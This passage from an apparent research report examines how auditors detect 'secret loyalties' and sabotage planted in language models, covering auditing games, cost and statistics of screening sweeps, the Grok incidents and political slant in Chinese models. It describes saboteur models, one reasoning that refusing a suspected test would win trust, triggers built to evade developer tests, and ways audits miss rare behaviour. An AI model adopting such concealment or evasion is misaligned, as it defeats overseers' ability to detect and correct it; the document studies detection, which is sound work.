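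The preference for Russia is a secret loyalty in the ordinary sense, since the researchers planted it on purpose and it benefits one particular state. Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary questions often failed to bring it out, so the investigator had nothing to notice. It was also one of six behaviours they had used to refine their tools, so any success on the Russia models is weaker evidence of how the tools would perform on a loyalty that was not used to refine them.

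### Anthropic's audit of saboteurs

A company that audits its own model before release can use people as well as agents. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of Anthropic's audit of new Claude models. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but behave mostly normally elsewhere, and included two benign versions for comparison. They did not train the saboteurs to avoid detection in the audit.

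Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, but Bowman also found several examples of open sabotage by every saboteur.

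Petri's overall report clearly exposed only one of the three. Petri almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but the evidence was lost when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of conversations. The two benign models also misbehaved more than a normal Claude model, which made the averages harder to tell apart. Bowman succeeded by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Similarly, when Lamerton and Roger tested their 7B model at the highest affordance level, Petri's scores did not consistently distinguish the loyal model from the original, but reading the conversations did. An audit that depends on averages will be bad at finding rare, serious behaviour.

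Bowman knew what kind of behaviour to look for, which gave him an important advantage over someone looking for a secret loyalty. Petri even had a separate score for unprompted sabotage of Anthropic. This is a little like knowing the principal, except that Anthropic was the victim rather than the beneficiary. The saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave him more chances to catch them.

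One conversation shows how a more careful model might have escaped detection. An employee demanded that the model deploy another AI system without permission. The model's written reasoning included its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and the possibility that the request was a test, in which case refusing might earn it trust and more freedom later. The model then refused, as the company would have wanted, so only its written reasoning revealed the hidden goal in this conversation.

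Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. An auditor would need to measure a model's average performance over many tasks, and the researchers had not seen their agents do this effectively. The purchasing assistant poses the same problem, because no single ranking proves that it favours Norvane. If the 2,100 conversations had been as varied as the assistant's ordinary work, they would probably not have contained any biased rankings.

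### A blind trial with a possible loyalty

The hackathon that produced LoyalLens in July 2026 also included a blind test on secret loyalties. Alamerton released *Alamerton/sl-organism-a-7b*, a modified Qwen model with 7 billion weights, and asked participants to determine whether it had a secret loyalty and, if so, when the loyalty activated and what it did. The description says only that the model may contain a hidden behaviour, so participants had to consider that it might be clean. They had the weights and knew which public model it came from, which is more than many outside auditors would have.

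One participant described a black-box audit of this model in *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*. The model denied having a hidden loyalty. In business situations, it played down security flaws in fictional software and advised against disclosing them. The participant then gave it pairs of business and legal scenarios that differed only in the name of the organisation. It recommended strict regulatory scrutiny for one company, but made excuses for the other's market power and suggested ways to manage its public image.

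The participant took this as clear bias towards a target, but it could also be an ordinary preference that the model had before anyone modified it. The account includes no results from running the same scenarios on the original Qwen model, which would have helped to tell the two apart, and no confirmation from the organisers that the favoured company was the planted principal. The result is a reasonable lead but can't count as a successful detection.

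More direct evidence may come from a research programme run by Alfie Lamerton and Joe Kwon, who want researchers to try methods including white-box audits and auditing agents on models with secret loyalties (MATS, *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*).

### How hard did the red teams try?

The red teams in these games put limited effort into defeating the audit. Marks and colleagues and *AuditBench* trained their models not to confess, but neither is known to have trained against the features in a sparse autoencoder, and Treutlein and colleagues deliberately left out concealment. An attacker with more time could run published auditing tools on the model and keep adjusting it until the tools found nothing. Audits would probably succeed less often against such an attacker, since stronger training against confession was enough to make the white-box tools in *AuditBench* hinder the audit rather than help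 it.

Test models can also be easy to catch because of accidental flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a mistake in their training data had taught some models to add an imaginary user's reply after their own answer. This happened in about a fifth of the conversations they sampled, almost always with models that had received the stronger training against confession. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An auditor who noticed such a flaw would have good reason to suspect tampering, even without knowing what the model was hiding. A real attacker might make a similar mistake, but a careful one would fix it.

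## What does screening before deployment cost, and how much can it cover?

An auditor with no leads has to use the sweep that Lamerton and Roger propose, which tries every plausible pair of principal and activation condition. Coverage is the share of possible pairs that the auditor has tested.

A hypothetical case with 50 principals and 200 conditions has 10,000 principal-condition pairs. At 20 audits per pair, full coverage takes 200,000 audits. An auditor who specifies only the principal and lets the auditing model generate the situations needs 50 × 20 = 1,000 audits, which is 200 times fewer. But even if each of those audits tested a different pair, they would cover only a tenth of the pairs, once each.

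### What one audit costs

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), which compares Petri with a simpler tool called SimpleAudit, measured an average of 717,000 tokens per Petri run. Nearly two thirds went to the auditor model, mostly because it rereads the growing conversation at each step. Providers charge less for this repeated text because they can cache it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7's prices per million tokens as $5 for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. Combining the two sources gives an estimate of about $3 per run.

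| Role | Cached input | New input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 306,000 | 150,000 | 11,000 | $1.18 |
| Judge | 62,000 | 63,000 | 14,000 | $0.70 |
| Target (split estimated from SimpleAudit) | – | 77,000 | 34,000 | $1.24 |

The true cost of an audit could be lower, because a run in that study seems to have covered several scenarios. It could also be higher with a stronger auditor and judge. When the researchers gave SimpleAudit both, its token use rose by a factor of 1.8, and the same increase would raise Petri's cost to about $5.60. Cost also depends on the length of the conversation. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* gives a default limit of 30 turns and lists this limit as one of the two main ways to control cost.

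For comparison, *Automated Benchmark Auditing* puts the cost of having an AI agent check 500 test questions for errors at $200 to $400, or 40 to 80 cents per question. Each check took only about 6 to 15 turns.

People then have to read the conversations that the judge flags as suspicious. The next table assumes that the judge flags 5 per cent of all conversations, and that a reviewer costs $100 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each flagged one.

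| | Principals alone | Every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Model use at $3 per audit | $3,000 | $600,000 |
| Flagged conversations | 50 | 10,000 |
| Review time | 12.5 hours | 2,500 hours |
| Cost of review | $1,250 | $250,000 |
| Total | $4,250 | $850,000 |

The share of flagged conversations could be much higher. Lamerton and Roger's unmodified 1.5B model produced loyal-looking output in 70 per cent of conversations when Petri played angry extremists. At that rate, reviewers would have to read 140,000 conversations, which would take 35,000 hours and cost $3.5 million.

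A brute-force search, which Lamerton and Roger call computationally prohibitive, would be too expensive for most researchers. A leading AI company could afford $850,000, and would pay less than list price to run its own models. The bigger difficulties are that the company would have to repeat the sweep after each update and that 200 conditions may be far too few.

### Why a low success rate can be enough

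When Lamerton and Roger's auditor knew the principal but not the condition, no technique revealed the loyalty in more than 17 per cent of completions, and most did far worse. But an auditor needs only one good lead. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a success rate of 10 per cent, an auditor who makes 30 attempts has a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At a rate of 3 per cent, that chance falls to 60 per cent, and the auditor would need 99 attempts to raise it to 95 per cent.

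In Lamerton and Roger's tests, an auditor who knew the principal and used all five techniques together got between 5 and 9 genuine confessions from each of the three main models, out of 150 completions per model. That gave the auditor a usable lead on all three models, provided the auditor could tell real confessions from invented ones. An auditor who didn't have the principal's name got no genuine confessions from 150 completions.

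Auditors still need to check each hit, because about a third of the confessions that Lamerton and Roger's judge flagged were false. A sweep also produces many false leads by chance. Suppose a clean model gives loyal-looking answers in 10 per cent of conversations, and the auditor follows up any pair with at least 6 such answers in 20. About 1.1 per cent of clean pairs, or roughly 110 of the 10,000, will reach that number by chance.

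The auditor can remove most of the clean pairs by running 20 new audits on each of the 110 pairs, for about $7,000. Only about one clean pair should pass again. A loyalty that appears in 40 per cent of conversations would have an 87 per cent chance of passing the first round and a 76 per cent chance of passing both.

The remaining pairs need matched controls. A full sweep provides some, because it tests the other 49 principals under the same condition. But it can't show whether the favouritism existed before anyone tampered with the model, and repeating the whole sweep on a clean version would double the cost of model use.

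### Why thirty attempts may not give thirty chances

The formula assumes that attempts fail independently. In practice, they often fail for the same reason. Lamerton and Roger got their 30 completions per technique by running ten prompts three times each, and an unsuitable prompt will probably fail all three times.

An audit's set-up can affect every attempt at once. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to audit coding assistants and varied the material they gave the auditor. One behaviour they measured was reward hacking, where the assistant uses an unintended workaround on an impossible task. They ran about 20 conversations for each combination of auditor, target and material, and a panel of judges scored the behaviour from 1 to 10.

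With one pair of models, letting the auditor browse a real codebase lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3. With another pair, giving the auditor records of the target's past behaviour raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only the abstract of the paper behind the records produced much of the same increase, so the auditor may have learned more from the description of the problem than from the target's behaviour. The increase disappeared under a different framing of the same behaviour, and neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours tested.

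None of these behaviours was a loyalty, but if loyalties were similarly sensitive, the calculation would change greatly. Suppose half of all possible set-ups reveal a loyalty in 20 per cent of attempts and the other half never do. The average is 10 per cent, but an auditor who makes 30 attempts with one randomly chosen set-up has only a 50 per cent chance of a hit, compared with 96 per cent if every set-up had the average rate. Spreading the same 30 attempts over ten set-ups raises the chance to 94 per cent, so varying the set-up is worth more than repeating the same one.

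Repeating a test can give false confidence in its score. *When No Benchmark Exists* found that Petri's scores stabilized within ten runs of the same test. That makes the score precise, but Slater and colleagues show that a different set-up might have produced a very different one.

How an auditor combines scores from repeated runs also affects whether rare behaviour is noticed. Meridian Labs explains that Petri averages the scores by default but can keep the highest instead. If one conversation in 20 scores 9 for worrying behaviour and the rest score 1, the average is only 1.4. An auditor looking for a loyalty that is rarely active should therefore use the highest score.

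### What a clean result proves

If none of n representative tests shows the loyal behaviour, the true rate could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a run of n clean tests would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model shows no sign of a secret loyalty in 1,000 tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of answers that serve such a loyalty is about 0.3 per cent. Even if the tests resembled ordinary use, this would still allow up to about 3,000 such answers in a million conversations.

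In the sweep, each pair gets only 20 audits, so the bound for each pair is about 14 per cent. The auditor can't pool all 200,000 clean audits to claim a bound of 0.0015 per cent for every pair, because a loyalty might appear under just one of them. If it appeared in 10 per cent of conversations under that pair, it would have a 12 per cent chance of escaping all 20 audits. A clean sweep gives no bound for untested pairs.

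An auditor can improve on this by testing the likeliest pairs first. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs account for 60 per cent of the risk, and a test has an 88 per cent chance of catching a loyalty in the pair it covers. Testing only those 1,000 would catch the loyalty 53 per cent of the time, at a tenth of the cost of testing every pair. If all pairs were equally likely, testing 1,000 would catch it only 9 per cent of the time.

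Tests that produce no result should not count towards n. Lamerton and Roger's judge returned no verdict on 271 of 34,447 turns, even after three retries, because the content set off moderation filters. Of those failures, 83 per cent were in conversations that met the activation condition. This had little effect on their results, but a screen that treated missing verdicts as clean would lose evidence from the conversations most likely to contain it. Slater and colleagues had a similar problem when the provider of one of their auditor models blocked its requests as a possible cybersecurity risk. Meridian Labs advises checking Petri's scores for failed audits first, then repeating or dropping those conversations.

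### Finding a slight but constant bias

A broad loyalty may show as a small shift in many answers, with no single answer that looks wrong. Suppose the executive's research model recommends an option in 50 per cent of evenly balanced decisions, but in 52 per cent when the option would benefit the chief executive. An auditor who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, and a 5 per cent risk of seeing one that isn't there, needs

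(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800

answers in each group, or about 20,000 in total. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. Halving the shift would roughly quadruple the sample.

The answers themselves are cheap. With 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output, each costs about 2 cents at the Opus 4.7 prices, so 20,000 cost $400. Three things make the test harder than that suggests:

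- An auditor who tests 50 principals at the 5 per cent level should expect two or three false alarms from a clean model. A stricter level of 0.1 per cent per principal takes about 21,000 answers per group.
- The model might have favoured the executive's options before anyone tampered with it. Comparing its bias with that of a clean version takes four groups of about 20,000 answers.
- The decisions have to differ from one another. Ten thousand answers to rewordings of the same ten decisions give much less information than 10,000 separate decisions, and someone has to write those and check that they are evenly balanced.

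An auditor can reduce the number of test cases needed by using matched pairs, submitting each decision twice and changing only who benefits. Most answers will stay the same, and the test depends on the few that change. If one pair in ten changes, about 2,000 pairs are enough. None of this helps if the model recognises the test.

### Are there only a few plausible principals?

Banerjee is optimistic about testing principals one by one, because the list is short. It includes senior officials in hostile states, officials in the United States and allied countries who might misuse such a model, leaders of AI companies, and technical insiders with access to the training systems. The list has about 25 names, or as many as 2,000 with the wider group of insiders, and Banerjee considers even the longer version feasible to test. Banerjee also expects secret loyalties to involve fairly predictable misbehaviour,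 which realistic tests could look for.

At 20 audits per principal, testing 25 principals without varying the conditions would cost about $1,500 in model use, and testing 2,000 would cost $120,000. Testing each principal under 200 conditions would raise these costs to $300,000 and $24 million. Banerjee's argument therefore works well for the principals' names, but most of the cost comes from testing the conditions.

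The list also depends on which harms the auditor is worried about. Banerjee is concerned with catastrophic harm and so doesn't list an equipment manufacturer. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues include corporations and any other identifiable actor with the means and motive, which would add Norvane and thousands of other companies. A city that buys a purchasing assistant could start with its own suppliers.

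Even a complete list of principals can omit names that an auditor needs to test. Norvane could bid through a shell company, and an auditor who submitted bids only under Norvane's name would find nothing. Testing ten names for each principal would take ten times as many tests. But the attacker would have to teach the model to recognise the shell company, which would leave another clue in the training data.

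A loyalty can extend to people who resemble the principal, as it did in Lamerton and Roger's 7B model without refusal training. Testing a model on any prominent member of the principal's faction might therefore expose the loyalty, but comparing that member with a control from the same faction would hide it.

Sometimes the actor who benefits never appears in the conversation. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attacker who buys certain shares and then makes financial models too optimistic about them. They doubt that the profit would justify the effort, but in such a case an audit could reveal that the model overrates a company without revealing the trader who gains. An unknown individual is a less likely principal for a broad loyalty, which requires information about who the principal is and what would help them. Such a person could still use a password that makes the model serve whoever types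 it.

The most serious objection is that nobody may be able to guess the condition that triggers a secret loyalty. A password of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities. Combinations of ordinary conditions also multiply quickly. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two cues at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company, so that a developer's own tests don't set it off. The 200 conditions form 19,900 pairs. Testing every pair for 50 principals, with 20 audits per principal, would take almost 20 million audits and cost about $60 million in model use.

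Lamerton and Roger suggest shortening the list of conditions to test by concentrating on likely threats and grouping conditions with similar meanings. For example, an auditor might test bids for transformers and assume that bids for switchgear would give the same result. This is risky because, in their own models, the loyalty responded well to conversations written by a different model but much less reliably to those written by Petri.

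Banerjee's argument is strongest for broad loyalties, because many different situations would activate them and the auditor may not need to guess a condition. The main obstacle for these loyalties is evaluation awareness. Banerjee also points out that defenders need to catch each attacker only once. A company can fire an insider it catches, and prosecutors can charge them, so even a screen with partial coverage might deter insiders. Deterrence works less well against states, which are hard to keep out and hard to punish. Keeping the list of tested conditions secret would also help, since an attacker who knew the list could choose a condition that isn't on it.

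### Access, staff and time

The three main kinds of check need different things from the company that built the model.

| | Access | Staff | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Training data, filters and records of origin | Data engineers, and reviewers for flagged examples | One pass over each new dataset |
| Behavioural tests | Permission to send the model messages | One or more people to set up the tests, and reviewers for flagged conversations | Hours for a standard run, months for a large sweep at the same speed |
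| White-box audits | Weights, activations or full predictions, and preferably a clean version | Interpretability specialists | Depends on the method and the size of the model |

The cost of checking data depends mainly on the size of the dataset. Reading 60,000 fine-tuning conversations of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $600 at the Opus 4.7 price for new input. Reading a trillion tokens of pretraining text would cost $5 million, and the 100 trillion tokens in Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical example would cost $500 million. Cheaper models would reduce these costs, but a company can still check its fine-tuning data far more closely than its pretraining data, and outsiders can rarely check either.

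Behavioural tests are the easiest to start. Anthropic introduced Petri as a way to test hypotheses "in minutes" with "minimal researcher effort". According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a full run of more than 170 standard scenarios typically takes a few hours. If that means three hours, 1,000 audits would take about 18 hours at the same speed, and 200,000 would take nearly five months. Providers' usage limits are usually what slows outside auditors, so a company testing its own model could go much faster. Slater and colleagues recommend careful trial runs first, because the results depend heavily on the set-up. Those runs take time from people who understand the tool, and Anthropic's estimate of minutes doesn't include that time.

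White-box audits vary most in cost. Diff Mining needs only the predictions of two versions of a model on ordinary text. Haselhorst and colleagues' method requires training a copy of the model on about 10,000 prompts. This is manageable for the models they used, which have 7 to 9 billion weights, but much more expensive for a frontier model. Banerjee and Aarne expect a comprehensive audit of a model with hundreds of billions or trillions of weights to need a great deal of computing power. They want companies to run automated black-box and white-box tests at every checkpoint and recommend giving model auditors access to the training data where possible.

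Combining the checks can save more than it costs. If a clue in the weights or training data pointed to one principal, the model bill for the sweep would fall from $600,000 to $12,000.

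## What can be found only after release?

After release, users give the model bids, arguments and unfinished programs that no tester would have thought of, and these can activate a secret loyalty without anyone having to guess what triggers it.

After release, people independent of the developer can compare the model's answers, publish what they find and repeat each other's tests. The developer also collects records of users' questions and the model's replies. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run white-box checks.

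These advantages often belong to different people. Suppose 500 cities each have 2,000 conversations with the purchasing assistant. At the rates assumed earlier, the million conversations contain about 70 biased rankings, an average of 0.14 per city, so most cities get none. The pattern is visible only in the combined records, which the cities don't have and the developer may have promised not to read. A loyalty that produces bizarre answers is much easier to catch, because one user can recognise it from one reply.

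### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 late on Wednesday 9 July 2025, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. By Friday, several users had noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering.

After Grok's release, users found that it searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering some political questions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) heard about this from Jeremy Howard, who had followed other users' posts about it. Willison bought a subscription and reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt, when he asked for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok's displayed reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the subject and the comment that his stance could provide context "given his influence".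 Grok then answered "Israel". The Decoder (2025) reported similar searches on abortion and US immigration.

Grok readily showed Willison its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. The prompt was the obvious place to look for an explanation, but it didn't mention Musk. It included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison's best guess was that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner.

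Two observations support this guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok compared the arguments for each side at length. Another user saw it search for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answer "Palestine". A model trained to promote Musk's views would have no obvious reason to do either, but a few conversations aren't enough to be sure.

On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation, saying the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". Willison (2025) found the correction in xAI's published prompts. xAI had added a line telling Grok to base its responses on independent analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This changed the model's instructions but not its weights, so the underlying tendency may have remained.

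Nobody has shown that anyone planted the behaviour in the xAI case, so it is not a proven secret loyalty. The behaviour was also visible in the model's displayed reasoning, but users took two days to find it and xAI took four more to respond. Without that reasoning, users would have seen only a one-word answer that varied from one attempt to the next.

### The altered prompt of May 2025

Two months earlier, Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked about a player's statistics and got such a reply. The replies were public, so users could see that others were getting them too. When a user asked why, Grok replied that its creators had told it to address the topic, according to a news report carried by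 SpaceDaily. Musk had previously accused South African leaders of pushing for such a genocide.

Grok's outburst about "white genocide" lasted a few hours on Wednesday 14 May. On Thursday night, xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the change had bypassed its review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks on employees and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company didn't say what had happened to the people responsible. According to The Decoder, xAI had also blamed a February incident on an unauthorised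 change.

According to xAI, somebody caused this behaviour on purpose, but with an instruction rather than through training. Nobody has established whom it was meant to serve, so this isn't a proven secret loyalty either. Screening the weights before release couldn't have prevented it, because the instruction was added later and didn't alter the weights. An instruction that affected only questions about one company would probably have lasted longer than a few hours. Publishing the prompts makes such a change easier to find, if the published version is the one in use.

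### Comparing released models with one another

Outsiders who have no clean version of a released model can compare it with models from other companies. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to every model and turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, they calculate how far one model's answer is from the others:

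δ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n

Here d₁ to dₙ are the distances between that model's answer and the answers of the n other models. The first method averages δ over all the questions and tests whether the suspect model's average is significantly higher than the rest. A second method has a language model grade the answers for evasiveness, refusals and slant.

They applied this method to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, using 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. R1 deviated from the other models on DeepSeek's own website but not when Amazon hosted it, so the company's service seems to have caused at least part of the difference. The method can detect that a model is unusual, but it can't show whether anyone intended this, and it will miss a bias that all the models share. It also requires someone to choose the subjects to test beforehand.

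*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a plainer example of interference by a host. When the researchers gave a headline about the jailed Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai to an agent running on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Moonshot's service cut off the reply with an "unknown error".

The US government has run larger comparisons through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, though the absolute rates were fairly low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 per cent of its English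 answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

The language mattered even more for Kimi K2 Thinking. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. An auditor who tested only in English would have missed most of the effect. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

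CAISI also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their task. This is a security weakness rather than a loyalty, because such an agent will obey anyone who knows how to plant the instructions.

The public cannot use an evaluation until someone publishes it. In Just Security, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months.

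### A swap test across 37 countries

Most tests of Chinese models use questions about China. In April 2026, a researcher at the think tank CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5 switched to Chinese government messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. A question about human rights in Estonia could produce a statement about China's achievements. Questions about food and geography did not cause this problem unless they concerned Taiwan.

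Swapping the countries showed that the topic triggered the behaviour, regardless of the country's relations with China. On the ten most affected topics, China substantially displaced the country asked about in 24 per cent of answers in English and 59 per cent in Mandarin.

A regulation can explain much of this. Before launching a service in China, a company must show that its model gives acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a set of 2,000 questions, many of them presumably political. Training a model to pass may make it cautious about anything that resembles those questions. The slant serves a particular state, but the rules behind it are public, and they do not require a model to change the subject from Estonia to China.

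The researcher asked each question once per language and had Claude score the answers. The questions went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, and those hosts may add their own prompts. The results therefore show what OpenRouter's users received and may not hold for the models themselves.

### Does DeepSeek write worse code for China's opponents?

A buyer of AI systems might fear that a secretly loyal model would write faulty code more than that it would slant an essay politically, which is easy to see. The security company CrowdStrike looked for faulty code from DeepSeek-R1 in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only the description of the customer, which had no bearing on the work. The customer might be a healthcare provider or a financial institution in Tibet,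 for example.

CrowdStrike used 121 descriptions and sent each task five times with each description, or 30,250 requests per model. It ran R1's published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. It also tested Western models for comparison. Another language model then rated the security of the code. A person checked 85 of these ratings and found that the model had correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable in 91 per cent of them.

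R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when the prompt didn't describe the customer, and in 27.2 per cent when it described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this rise of 8.2 percentage points an increase of almost 50 per cent, measured relative to the baseline.

This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 121 descriptions, some could show a large increase by chance. Each description received 250 responses. If the baseline also rests on 250, about two out of 120 harmless descriptions would show an increase this large by chance. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all had statistically significant effects, but it reports few of the underlying rates.

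The refusals are stronger evidence. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, while the Western models almost always agreed. In its reasoning, R1 often planned the program in detail but then refused to write it. No outside filter was in place, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

gersonkroiz's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* tried to repeat the code result with two of the political descriptions and a neutral one. It tested each description on 20 tasks, five times per task, and found no noticeable difference. But with only 100 responses per description, the test would find a significant difference only about 28 per cent of the time if the true rates were 19 and 27.2 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent would take about 410 responses per description.

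The two studies also found different baselines. In the repeat, R1's code counted as vulnerable about 85 per cent of the time even without a political description, which left little room for it to get worse. gersonkroiz warned that the failure to reproduce the result might be due to the method, since CrowdStrike had left out many details and the team had no security background.

### Explanations that need no intent

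CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party's values could have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which then made its work worse in general. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training causes bad behaviour to spread in this way.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which two OpenAI models and DeepSeek-V3.1 were trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. The models seemed well behaved in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt mentioned coding. Behaviour that appears only in certain contexts can therefore be a side effect of training, even though it would look to an auditor like a planted loyalty.

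What a test can show also depends on which groups it includes. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that code DeepSeek wrote for the Islamic State contained nearly twice as many flaws as normal. A general reluctance to help dangerous groups would explain this at least as well as a loyalty to Beijing. A better test would include groups that other governments condemn but China doesn't, and obscure places with no political significance.

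Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, tried a similar control in *What's in America's Code?* (2026), which tested four Chinese models and an American one. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the customer was a US federal agency, by 130, 20 and 5 per cent. The code from the fourth, Kimi, didn't change, and the American model showed no increase. Booz Allen found no backdoors.

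Booz Allen also wrote pairs of tasks for American agencies, with China as the adversary in one version and Russia in the other. This is a good way to distinguish a bias towards China from a tendency to refuse military work. According to the text, every Chinese model refused all the China versions and accepted all the Russia versions. But the accompanying chart contradicts this, as it shows no refusal rate above 80 per cent.

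Refusals complicate the code results too. Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs, mainly because the models refused the others. If a model refuses different tasks for different customers, the remaining programs can't be compared fairly. The study also gives a reason to check a model's reasoning, which can reveal a conflict that doesn't appear in its final answer. One model quoted a rule against military work in its reasoning, then did the work anyway, with more flaws than usual.

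### What outsiders can do with open weights

Outsiders who have a model's weights can run it without the company's filters, as CrowdStrike did, and try methods such as Microsoft's trigger scanner. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that users of a closed model can't tell whether a behavior comes from its weights or from a filter on the server.

Outsiders can also compare the internals of models from different companies. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features for two models at once, to find features that only one of them has. It found a feature for agreement with the Chinese government in a DeepSeek-R1 model and another in Alibaba's Qwen3. To test whether each feature controlled the model's answers, the researchers made it stronger or weaker while the model answered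 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tibet and Tiananmen Square. Nobody had to name the principal before the search, the step at which Lamerton and Roger's auditors failed. However, this slant was already well known and affects many subjects. A narrower loyalty, such as a preference for one bidder in electrical contracts, might have no feature of its own.

Other groups have edited R1's weights to remove its political censorship while largely preserving its benchmark scores. An edited model could serve as a matched control. If its code for Tibetan customers improved along with its answers about Tibet, that would support CrowdStrike's explanation.

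A model built from another may or may not inherit its slant. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test in which the company CTGT trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair about China, and found that the new model had not inherited the censorship. By contrast, MPF's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the guidance in them. The results may differ because CTGT trained a separate model on DeepSeek's answers, while developers who adapt an existing model keep most of its weights.

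### Searching the records of use

A developer with millions of conversations can't have people read them all, and users would object if it tried. It can instead have a language model summarise each conversation without personal details, group similar summaries, and show staff only the groups that include many users. Staff can then see what people use the model for and where it often goes wrong.

Precautions that protect users' privacy can also hide a loyalty. Removing names may remove the principal's name, and the small groups left out may include the rare situations that activate the loyalty. A summary such as "the assistant compared bids for transformers" would not show that the comparison was unfair.

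A targeted count would do much better. In the million conversations with the purchasing assistant, about 100 involve a Norvane bid. Suppose an honest assistant would rank Norvane first in 30 of them. A loyal one that favours Norvane 70 per cent of the time and is otherwise honest would rank it first in about 79. That gap is too large to be chance, although Norvane might have made better offers. The developer could check by rerunning the stored bids with the names swapped. This test would also be hard for the model to recognise, because the bids come from real use.

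Someone must sort the results by bidder to make the count, and the developer must have kept the conversations and have permission to reuse them. The developer has no records from people who run an open-weight model on their own machines. If an executive planted the loyalty, that person may also decide who gets to search the records.

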